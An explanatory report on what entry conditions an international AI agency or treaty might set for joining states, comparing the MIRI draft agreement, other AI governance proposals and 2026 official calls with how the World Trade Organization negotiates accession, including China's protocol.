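# Entry conditions for states joining an international AI agency

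## What is an accession condition, and why would an AI agency set any?

An accession condition, or entry condition, is something a state must do, prove or promise before it can join a treaty or international organisation. The European Union requires newcomers to adopt its whole body of law. The World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiates tariffs and trade rules with each newcomer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to forgo nuclear weapons. If governments set up an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI), they will have to decide what to require of states before they join, and whether strict terms would change how states behave or only keep out those that most need monitoring.

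As of December 2026, no agency has inspection powers over AI. The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needs something like it, according to Just Security. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the two bodies the UN has instead, both set up by the General Assembly in August 2025: a scientific panel that assesses evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which states look for common ground. Outside the UN, there are the Global Partnership on AI, a forum linked to the OECD, and the World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026 (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish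 global AI co-operation body*, 2026).

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In a speech four days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN framework convention and an institution with some of the IAEA's functions (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states only to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk (UN account carried by allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai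 Safety Framework*, 2026). He wants the framework within a year, however (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to agree common standards (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

A White House official said that the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, telling the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". It also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the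 United States objects more to institutions than to agreements. For now, anyone designing entry terms for an AI agency has to rely on evidence from other fields.

### Signing, ratifying and acceding

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and then ratification. It signs within a period that the treaty sets. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty's duties, but it signals that the state intends to proceed and obliges it to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, which for a treaty among many states normally means sending a formal document to the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's papers. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, which follows the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, explains that the gap between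 the two steps gives the state time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires.

In the strict legal sense, accession is the single step by which a state that did not sign a treaty becomes a party to it. It has the same legal effect as ratification, but it is possible only if the treaty allows it or all the parties later agree to it. In writing about international organisations, accession has a wider meaning, used here, of joining a treaty or organisation that the state did not found.

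Founders and later members can face quite different terms. Under Article XI of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the parties to the 1947 trade agreement became original members once they accepted the new agreement and had their schedules of market-opening commitments attached to it. Under Article XII, any later candidate joins "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". The founders had bargained with one another while the text could still change, whereas a later candidate bargains alone with the existing members (the incumbents) over how much it will add to a text it had no hand in writing.

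Some treaties don't give their members that chance, because they are open to any state that accepts the text. One example is the agreement on the privileges and immunities of the International Criminal Court, whose final clauses are in the University of Nottingham's *Signature/ratification/acceptance/approval/accession*. All states could sign it between 10 September 2002 and 30 June 2004, and all states may accede to it without a vote, by sending a document to the UN Secretary-General. In some organisations, members instead decide on each application. At the WTO, two thirds of them must approve the terms. In the nuclear field, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is open to all states, while the IAEA's members vote on new members.

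An open treaty is quick to join and hard for a hostile neighbour to obstruct, but its only condition is acceptance of the text, which is the same for every state. If existing members vote on admission, they can ask for proof, fit the terms to the candidate and refuse. They can also ask for things that have little to do with the organisation's purpose.

### Frontier AI, compute and FLOP

Most of the conditions discussed for AI concern only a small part of the technology, *frontier AI*, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Which systems count as frontier AI therefore changes as the technology improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many experts expect such systems to exceed human performance on most tasks in the coming years. It also lists the failures that developers already have to prevent, including cyberattacks by malicious users and theft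 of sensitive data.

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train an AI system, which means adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data, and afterwards to run it. Specialised chips in large data centres supply most of it. The unit for measuring a training run is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and a company runs 10,000 such chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At full speed they would perform

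10^15 × 10,000 × 8,640,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of full speed, the total would be about 3.5 × 10^25.

Compute attracts people who design treaties because chips and data centres are physical objects, whereas a trained model is a file that its owner can copy and hide. The number and speed of the chips and data centres also limit how much training a state's companies can do in a given time. They come from few suppliers: Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, names Nvidia and TSMC for the chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for the cloud infrastructure. A *compute declaration* is a state's report of the AI chips, data centres and large training runs on its territory.

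### Before, at or after entry

A demand on a state can take effect at three moments, and the choice of moment matters about as much as the demand itself. For example, a state might have to ensure that the agency learns of every training run above a certain number of FLOP.

The agency could ask for this before entry. The candidate would then have to pass a law that obliges companies to report such runs and penalizes those that don't, and incumbents would read the law before admitting the candidate. The candidate does the work and spends the political capital before it gets any benefits of membership, and its parliament may refuse to pass the law. The incumbents get a legal text, but they do not yet know whether any company obeys it.

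If a state must declare its compute at entry, it submits the declaration with its document of ratification or accession. A government that has the information can do this in weeks, and the agency gains a baseline for later comparison. But the declaration covers only a single day, and a state could leave out a data centre. The agency would have trouble noticing the omission because it would not yet have the right to enter the territory.

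The third possibility is to admit the state on its promise and check afterwards. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* sketches a system in which inspectors work on site beside laboratory and data-centre staff, question employees about their work and examine the hardware by hand. This gives much better evidence of conduct than a statute or a declaration. But by then the agency has already given the state what it wanted. If the state obstructs the inspectors, the agency can protest, or suspend or expel the state, but expulsion also ends the inspections.

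The timing of a duty therefore determines who bears the risk. A candidate that must comply before entry may reform its law and still be refused, while a duty that falls after entry leaves existing members with the risk that they have admitted a state that never meant to comply. An agency could also apply the same duty at all three moments, though this would make the queue longer.

### What an AI agency might ask for

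The conditions under discussion fall into four families.

**Accepting verification and declaring compute.** Verification lets others check whether a state's declarations and conduct match its promises. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what could be checked: the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied, the results of those tests, and the size and speed of computing resources. It adds that the checks should not expose a system's secrets or weaken its security. That condition is hard to meet. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or to training processes.

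**Adopting national AI law.** Treaties bind states, but private companies do most of the frontier AI work. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states and a verification system with the force of international law, cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its tests of an AI model for review. Only a government with the right statute can do that, and few have one. Sofi lists only California, the European Union and, from 2027, New York as requiring developers even to publish a risk framework.

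A condition on **meeting safety standards** applies to the AI systems themselves. In their September statement, the 21 countries ask for mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres spoke to the Security Council of common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate risk. A state could have an AI law and still fail such a condition if the law let companies release systems after weak tests. Rewards other than membership could also depend on a standard. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued in November that access to markets should depend on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which allAfrica says 18 heads of state and government had signed.

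An agency could require states to **renounce some AI development**. States would give up little under a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put to the Security Council as a narrow agreement that all countries could support, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). They would give up far more under a published draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would halt work towards AI capable enough to disempower humanity until states could do that work safely. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that it was too late for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake.

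### Reasons for and against

The usual argument for conditions starts from trust. A government that restrains its own companies wants to know that other governments are doing the same, and at present it has no good way to find out. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* compares this to nuclear disarmament, which also fails when states can't check on each other. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* makes a similar point about claims concerning training runs and safety measures. A demanding entry condition supplies some of the missing information, because a state that meant to cheat would be less willing to meet it. But if only well-behaved states are willing to meet it, members will comply more than outsiders even when membership has changed nobody's conduct. Researchers call this a selection effect, as opposed to a constraining effect, where a state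 acts differently because it joined or wanted to join.

Conditions can also spread the burden evenly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Sofi reports that the company reasoned that such pledges do not work when competitors make none. States can reason in the same way, but if all members accept the same condition, none can use another member's lack of commitment as an excuse. A holdout, meaning a state that stays outside although the agency needs it, is not bound by the condition, and one holdout with large laboratories might be enough to bring the excuse back.

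Existing members also have the most bargaining power before a state joins, while they still have something to withhold. That power depends on how much the candidate wants to join. Chatham House observes that many countries of the Global South prioritise access to AI infrastructure, data and computing resources over regulation, so an agency that could offer such access might ask a good deal of them. According to the same analysis, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry that it can regulate at home if it chooses. An AI agency would therefore have the most leverage over the states whose conduct has the least effect on frontier risk.

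This is also the main case against strict terms. The September statement was not binding, yet six of the most important AI powers did not join it. They may not have objected to its content (Britain says it wants to broker a global agreement of its own), but binding conditions would hardly make signing easier. Conditions also take time to meet. The European Union negotiated its AI Act for years, and an agency that required every candidate to pass a comparable law first could open with very few members.

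Resentment is harder to measure, but it already exists. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained in November that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them, and Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. If a handful of AI powers write the entry terms, most of the world will have to apply under terms it did not write. The WTO agreement asks its poorest members only for commitments that fit their development needs and administrative capacity, but that clause is in the article on original members, and the article on accession has no equivalent. A country with no frontier laboratory and few AI chips would have almost nothing to declare to an AI agency, but a uniform condition would still require it to draft a declaration law and staff an office to carry it out.

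## What entry terms have been proposed for an AI agency or treaty?

Proposals for AI treaties cover members' obligations at length but barely address how a state becomes a member. The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI's staff expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft as an agreement between the United States and China, "to be later joined by other nations".

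None of the fifteen articles in MIRI's draft agreement covers signature, ratification or accession, and none sets the number of ratifications needed before the agreement takes effect. The draft uses the phrase "entry into force" only to start deadlines. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the drafters used as a model, covers these points in one article. It allows any state to join, and it took effect once its three depositary governments and 40 other signatories had ratified it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the MIRI text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same gap. Its drafters write that they are not well versed in international law and mean the text as an illustration. They may not have thought about admission, though the duties are heavy and they want nearly every state to accept them.

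### What a member would owe under the MIRI draft

A member would have to ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP on its territory. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance, and smaller runs would need none. The drafters measure computing capacity in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half of its top speed in low-precision arithmetic, an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so sixteen would reach the lower limit in

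10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week. They would need two years to reach the upper limit. The 100-day run in the earlier example, at about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, would be 35 times the upper limit.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A state with a frontier laboratory would therefore have to reduce the scale of its training, not just stop increasing it. Its companies could keep running their existing models but could not train any of them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

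For a training run in the supervised band, the state would have to hand over the training code, give officials supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing, on site, and either side could refuse. A company in Brazil or South Korea would need permission from two foreign governments to train a mid-sized model.

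Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each member would have to find every chip cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s and move it into a declared facility. It would also have to submit a register of the chips, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Members would accept continuous on-site monitoring of how their chips are used. These obligations all apply after entry. Scher and colleagues expect states to have begun tracking their larger clusters beforehand, but the articles do not make this a condition of entry.

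The deadline also conflicts with the drafters' own timetable. In an appendix, they expect authorities to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take until the second year. If an agency enforced the 120-day rule as written, many honest governments would breach it.

Each member would also have to create a domestic agency or empower an existing one. The agency would keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to restricted research, penalise those who do restricted work and set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. If existing law did not allow such penalties, the state would have to change it. There is no deadline for this change, though a state without such a law could do little to stop a company from breaking the research ban.

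Any member could request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a site where it suspects a breach. Once the Executive Council approved the visit, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The host could object to individual inspectors, and no state would face more than 20 such visits a year. But the Council decides by consensus and its only initial members are the United States and China, so only these two countries could block inspections of their own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own verification with their intelligence services. In the version that accompanies the book, a majority of a 15-seat council could order an inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would all have seats but no veto.

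### Joining late

Neither text has an accession article, so it is unclear who would decide whether a state could join. If the MIRI agreement were open to any state that accepted it, the Council could not refuse an applicant. But the Council "determines overall policy", and if that power covered admissions, the United States and China would each have a veto.

The question is most awkward for Taiwan, where TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips. China would be unlikely to let Taiwan join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could instead declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it already accepts similar inspections of its nuclear facilities by the IAEA under an arrangement with the United States. This approach would solve the monitoring problem but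 would not make Taiwan a party, and under Article I only parties may own or operate such chips and factories.

States that join late would also have trouble with the 120-day deadline. It runs from the date the agreement enters into force, so a country that joined in the third year would miss it before becoming a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by counting from the day the convention takes effect for each state. The MIRI draft also doesn't deal with models that a state's companies trained before it joined. The state might have to delete them. If it could keep them, it might have an advantage over members that had obeyed the limit from the start, which would give other governments a reason to delay joining.

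A new member would also have little control over the agreement. The Council could amend it by consensus among its own members, while the other parties could only send the Council recommendations. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the FLOP limits for thirty days, and the Council could then keep the change in force. The technical body would pass everything it learned about a member's chips and training runs to the United States and China.

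Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to consent, and that no deal is viable without these two. They leave open which other states might gain seats, but expect the choice to depend on bargaining strength. Only Council members would pay for the regular budget, which would partly compensate the members without a seat.

The version that accompanies the book differs on nearly all of these points. Each party would have one vote in a conference of all parties, and ten of the fifteen council seats would go to elected members from different regions. Any single party could block an amendment. The agency would keep information on declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. But every member would pay, on a scale derived from the UN's. This would be a much better offer for a middle-sized country, though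 the United States and China might well reject it because the other members could outvote them on policy and inspections.

Under both texts, members may take "Protective Actions" against anyone who is building superintelligence or is about to. As a last resort, these include sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The other members promise not to treat a measured action of this kind as a provocation and not to retaliate, so a state that joined would agree in advance not to answer certain attacks on its own territory. The Council would review each attack only afterwards.

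### Outside the agreement

The agreement would also affect states that refuse to join. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. Members would also have to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop non-members from developing superintelligence, and the clause on Protective Actions covers non-members as well as members. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so the drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. They interpret that right broadly enough to cover pre-emptive action against a technology that nobody has built yet, a reading many governments would dispute.

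The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues deliberately puts pressure on states to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a halt by the two powers without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. They expect most other countries to follow once these two agree, for the sake of security and access to AI infrastructure, and they would use sanctions on some of the rest. The main reward for joining is access to chips, which members could normally trade with each other. Companies in non-member states could still rent monitored chips over the internet, which leaves a large gap in the threat to outsiders, though the proposal mentions that members could close it.

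Chip-making equipment would be harder for members to obtain. The Council would have to approve each transfer unanimously, after judging how likely the buyer was to divert the equipment or leave the agreement. The drafters worry that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. This approval amounts to a second admission test, which, unlike the first, has a stated criterion and a body to apply it.

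A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, either hand its large chip clusters and chip-making machines over to control approved by the Council or make them permanently unusable. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. A government that doubted it could meet the agreement's terms for decades would therefore have good reason not to join, and the agreement might lose states that would have complied for most of that time.

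The drafters do not expect anyone to adopt all of this at once. They sketch six stages, which they call a hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China declare that they will not use AI for certain purposes, such as first strikes on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home.
2. They tell each other in confidence about their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs. Other countries may begin to disclose data centres voluntarily.
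3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Its members use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it once they have solved those problems.

The second stage comes closest to an entry path for third countries, since they could use the reporting formats that the two powers had already tried out. A state that had filed such reports for several years would have a record that others could examine before it joined, though the proposal does not require such a record.

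### Other designs

Proposals from 2023 are now mostly of historical interest, as none became a negotiating text for governments. However, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) covers admission more thoroughly than the MIRI draft. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or individual AI projects, by judging whether a state's oversight of AI met international standards. If a jurisdiction was uncertified, states could ban imports of its goods made with AI anywhere in the supply chain and stop exporting specialised chips to it. The organisation could also require these trade restrictions as part of certification, so each newly certified state would add to the pressure on the rest.

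A treaty usually ties trade benefits to participation, but certification separates them. A state could take part in the organisation while still failing the test, and it would get the trade benefits only after passing. Expulsion ends inspections, but the organisation could withdraw a state's certificate without expelling it. The strength of that threat would depend on the size of the market that requires certification. If the United States stayed uncertified, other countries would have to choose between enforcing the import ban against American products and abandoning it.

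In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further, proposing that a single institution, supported by its member states, be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would have to give up such work at home, and they would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The paper doesn't address whether governments could be persuaded to agree to this. In *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Miotti and Wasil centered their proposal on a ban on training above an agreed amount of compute, like the upper limit in the MIRI draft.

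*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that would require less of a state with large laboratories. Development above a compute threshold could continue under strict oversight, with audits of the models and of the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk became unacceptable, so the state would give up the final say over its companies' riskiest projects.

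Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has considered Intelsat as a model. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded this satellite consortium in 1964. Its members invested in a shared system and had votes in proportion to their stakes, which gave the United States a majority at first. A similar AI project would begin with the United States and close allies, including countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry, and others could join later. Joining states would contribute money or a place in the supply chain and gain a share in the technology. The model suits states with something to invest but offers China little, at least at the start.

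### The official calls of 2026

Governments began to ask for an institution in September 2026, and they have been much vaguer than the researchers. Finland and Norway led the first call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The version published on 21 September carries the names of leaders or ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission; news reports the next day counted 21 countries. It asks UN members only to "explore creating an international institution". It does not call for binding oversight by governments, although Garekar describes it that way. It also contains no entry terms, so it is unclear whether every UN member could belong to the institution or what a member would have to accept.

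So far, states can join only the call itself, which remains open to other leaders who endorse it. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) points out that the United States and China are missing. The MIRI draft begins with those two states, and its researchers assumed that the two strongest powers would agree first and bring in the others. The other states have instead started without them, and they have no chips or market access to withhold from either power on the scale that the draft requires.

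Singapore also signed the call. A few days later its foreign minister, Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN framework convention, a broad treaty that would set out principles and institutions and leave the detail for later. According to Garekar, he wanted all states to have a meaningful stake in any lasting arrangement, including those without advanced models or much money. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that he gave the treaties on climate change and the law of the sea as examples. Both are open to states in general, and neither requires a state to pass a test before joining.

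Balakrishnan named no entry terms either, but his examples suggest an open treaty with light duties at the start. Such a convention could gain members quickly, but the harder obligations would have to come in later agreements, which a state could decline to join while staying in the convention. Climate treaties developed in roughly this way. The United States ratified the 1992 convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries.

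France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not signed the September call, but they signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is probably the text that allAfrica called the Paris Call and credited with the support of 18 heads of state and government. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, want better reporting of serious incidents and cite the September call with approval. On an institution, they agree only that it is worth exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. The declaration is easier to sign than the call, partly because it creates nothing that a state would have to join.

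The table covers the proposals that treat members and outsiders differently, together with the two September calls.

| Proposal | Who takes part | What members must do | Who decides | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (2025) | The United States and China, then others; no accession article | Ban training above 10^24 FLOP; register chips within 120 days; set up a domestic agency | The United States and China, by consensus | No relevant AI chips; sanctions; force as a last resort |
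| If Anyone Builds It (2025) | States in general; no accession article | Much the same, but under an international agency | A 15-seat council and a conference of all members | Much the same |
| Trager and colleagues (2023) | Jurisdictions that pass certification | Regulate AI to international standards | An International AI Organization | Import bans and chip export controls |
| MAGIC (2023) | States that sign | Leave advanced AI to the consortium | The consortium's member states | A moratorium and no share of the benefits |
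| Finland and Norway's call (2026) | Open | No entry terms | Open | No provision |
| Singapore's proposal (2026) | All states should have a stake | No entry terms | Open | No provision |

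## How does the World Trade Organization bargain with a state that wants to join?

The WTO's founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement of 1994, is almost as brief on admission as the proposed AI treaties. Under Article XII, members agree on terms with each candidate, which can be a state or a customs territory that runs its own trade policy, such as Taiwan. The article doesn't list what members may ask for, and they have worked out the rest in practice.

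*"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System* (Qin, 2003) distinguishes two kinds of duties that WTO members have. Market-access duties differ between members, since each promises its own maximum tariffs and its own openings for foreign service companies. The rules of conduct, for example on subsidies or product standards, are in principle the same for everyone. But the open wording of Article XII sets no limit on the terms of entry, so beyond bargaining over tariffs and services, incumbents can write extra rules that bind only the candidate. Qin calls this a loophole. A promise that goes beyond what the general agreements ask of members is called a *WTO-plus commitment*.

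The WTO's founders wanted a single set of rules, but they took the wording on accession from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 (GATT), under which special rules were common. Poland, Romania and Hungary, for instance, joined the GATT on terms adapted to their centrally planned economies.

### From application to membership

Members first accept the application and set up a *working party*, a committee that any member may join. The candidate submits a memorandum on its trade regime, covering its tariffs, licences, subsidies and state-owned companies, and the laws behind them. Members send written questions, the candidate answers in writing, and the working party meets to discuss the answers, which usually lead to more questions.

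Ethiopia applied to join in 2003 and has since reviewed more than 460 legal instruments, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Advances WTO Accession Negotiations At Eighth Working Party Meeting in Geneva* (2026). After the eighth meeting, in November 2026, members had until 8 December to send further questions. Uzbekistan answered more than 400 questions and filed over 30 documents around two meetings in 2026, according to *JSTga aʼzo böliş* (2026) from the state news agency UZA.

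Meanwhile, individual members bargain with the candidate over tariffs and services. According to the American Institute in Taiwan, a committee of several agencies, chaired by the Office of the US Trade Representative, draws up the United States' requests. The candidate must extend to all members whatever it concedes to one, so the strictest terms apply, as FES (2009), a German political foundation, points out. If a candidate promises Japan a maximum tariff of 15 per cent on tractors, Brazil 10 per cent and the United States 8 per cent, it may charge no member more than 8 per cent. Each member can therefore concentrate on the goods its own exporters care about and benefit from the others' bargaining on everything else.

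By November, Ethiopia had signed 11 of its 17 bilateral agreements, the WTO (2026) reported. Uzbekistan had finished talks with 33 members but had agreed only nine commitment paragraphs in its draft working party report, according to UZA's *Jahon savdo tashkilotiga a’zolik jarayoni bo‘yicha muzokaralar davom etmoqda* (2026). The disputed texts concern state enterprises, pricing, subsidies, investment measures and exclusive rights. Uzbekistan also wants the farm support allowance that developing countries normally receive, 10 per cent of the value of production, whereas China had to accept 8.5 per cent.

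When the talks end, the WTO's secretariat merges the bilateral agreements into one schedule for goods and another for services, and the members that signed those agreements check the result. The working party report records the discussion and contains the commitment paragraphs. A short treaty, the protocol of accession, makes the schedules and those paragraphs part of the WTO Agreement.

Although the treaty requires only a two-thirds vote, members approve the package by consensus, according to *WTO Accessions*, a guide by the US Trade Representative's office. This gives each existing member something close to a veto, which Georgia used against Russia for years. A member can also admit a newcomer but decline to apply the agreements to it. After approval, the candidate ratifies the package and becomes a member 30 days after notifying the WTO of its acceptance. For Comoros, which applied in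 2007, this last stage took about six months. Members approved its terms on 26 February 2024 and its parliament did so on 10 June, according to Freight News' *Comoros the WTO's 165th member* (2024), and it joined on 21 August.

### How long it takes

By October 2024, 38 governments had joined under Article XII. According to *WTO accession and the Trade Facilitation Agreement* (Hassan and Ahmed, 2024), they took about 10.5 years on average from the creation of the working party, and the least-developed countries took almost 13. But the 22 governments still negotiating had already spent an average of 19.5 years. The average for completed cases therefore understates how long accession takes, because it leaves out the slowest candidates.

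Kyrgyzstan joined in 1998, less than three years after applying. China took 15 years, counting from its request in July 1986 to resume its place in the GATT. Uzbekistan applied in December 1994 and is still negotiating 32 years later, though the talks stalled for 15 of those years, according to the WTO (2026).

Candidates cause some of the delay. Hassan and Ahmed mention governments that lose political momentum, cannot keep a negotiating team together or underestimate what the rules require. But existing members have little reason to hurry, because the process has no fixed schedule and they can usually keep trading with the candidate while they wait for a better offer.

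### What China agreed to

Before China joined, WTO-plus commitments were few and mostly alike. Of the other 15 newcomers that Qin examined, 14 promised to join the government procurement agreement, which is optional for existing members, or to open talks on joining it. Their protocols were no more than two pages of standard text. China's protocol has an 11-page main text and nine annexes, and it incorporates 143 paragraphs of the working party report.

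Some of the extra duties concern how China makes and publishes law. It must allow time for comment on almost all new trade measures before applying them, and answer enquiries from any person or company within 30 days, or 45 in exceptional cases. It must also translate every trade measure, including local ones, into English, French or Spanish within 90 days of applying it, a duty no other member had. Qin thought China was almost certain to breach some of these terms, and by the end of 2002 the US Trade Representative was reporting translation delays.

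Other clauses gave existing members extra rights against Chinese exports. Section 16 of the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) created a special safeguard, which let a member restrict imports of a Chinese product if they rose fast enough to cause or threaten "material injury" to its own producers. Ordinary safeguard rules require the injury to be "serious" and the restriction to apply to imports from all countries. If talks with China produced no agreement within 60 days, the member could act alone. The clause lapsed after 12 years. The United States used it in 2009 to put extra duties on Chinese tyres, and China challenged the duties at the WTO and lost.

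Section 15 dealt with dumping, which means selling a product abroad for less than its price at home. An importing country may add a duty to make up the difference. Because the Chinese state influenced many prices, the protocol let importers disregard Chinese prices and costs, and use prices from a third country instead, unless the producers could clearly show that their industry operated under market conditions. If a machine part sells for $80 abroad and $85 in China, the difference is $5, or about 6 per cent of the export price. If investigators instead use a price of $120 from another country, the difference rises to $40, and the duty can reach 50 per cent.

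The negotiators set the central provision of Section 15 to expire in December 2016 but did not make clear what would follow. The rest of the section stayed in force. China argued that importing countries now had to use Chinese prices, and the United States and the European Union disagreed. China brought a case against the EU but suspended it in 2019, so the WTO never issued a ruling.

The protocol also required a yearly review of China's compliance for eight years, and a final review by the tenth year. China had to supply information in advance to each WTO committee concerned. The General Council could then make recommendations, but the review gave it no power to punish a breach. A member that wanted to enforce a promise had to bring an ordinary WTO dispute.

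### How the export-duty clause was read

GATT rules generally forbid export quotas but allow export taxes. Indonesia, an original WTO member, taxes its palm-oil exports. China gave up most of this freedom when it joined. Section 11.3 of its accession protocol requires it to abolish all export taxes except those on products listed in Annex 6 and those that comply with GATT Article VIII, which covers customs fees.

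In 2009 the United States, the European Union and Mexico complained about Chinese duties and quotas on exports of raw materials, including bauxite, coke, magnesium and zinc. China defended some of the duties as measures to conserve resources or to protect health from pollution. GATT Article XX allows members to break ordinary trade rules for such purposes if they meet its tests.

A WTO panel ruled in 2011 that China could not use Article XX to defend the duties, and the Appellate Body, which heard appeals, agreed in January 2012. They relied on the wording of Section 11.3, which names two exceptions but does not mention Article XX. Section 5.1, on the right to import and export, begins by preserving China's right to regulate trade consistently with the WTO Agreement. In an earlier case about books and films, the Appellate Body had held that these words let China invoke Article XX. Section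 11.3 has no similar wording, so the Appellate Body inferred that the negotiators had not meant to make Article XX's exceptions available.

The outcome was odd because China could invoke Article XX to defend its export quotas, which the general rules prohibit, but not its export duties, which they permit. It failed to prove its case on the quotas. In 2014, in a dispute over rare earths, China lost again on whether Article XX covered its duties, although one of the three panellists dissented.

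A candidate can easily miss this risk. Its negotiators may assume that the organisation's general exceptions apply to whatever they sign, but judges who read the clause a decade later have only the text and a partial record of what the parties intended. China also had no simple way to correct the mistake. A member can renegotiate a tariff promise by offering compensation, but changing a rule normally requires an amendment. Members can grant a temporary waiver, but without consensus it needs the votes of three quarters of them.

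### Two classes of members

Before China joined, several members objected to WTO-plus commitments, which ask more of newcomers than of existing members. In discussions that Qin summarises, some called these demands an abuse of economic power and warned against creating two classes of member. Others replied that existing members were still adding to their own commitments and that some reciprocity was appropriate. Qin sides with the critics and argues that rules made for one member do not belong in a system of common rules.

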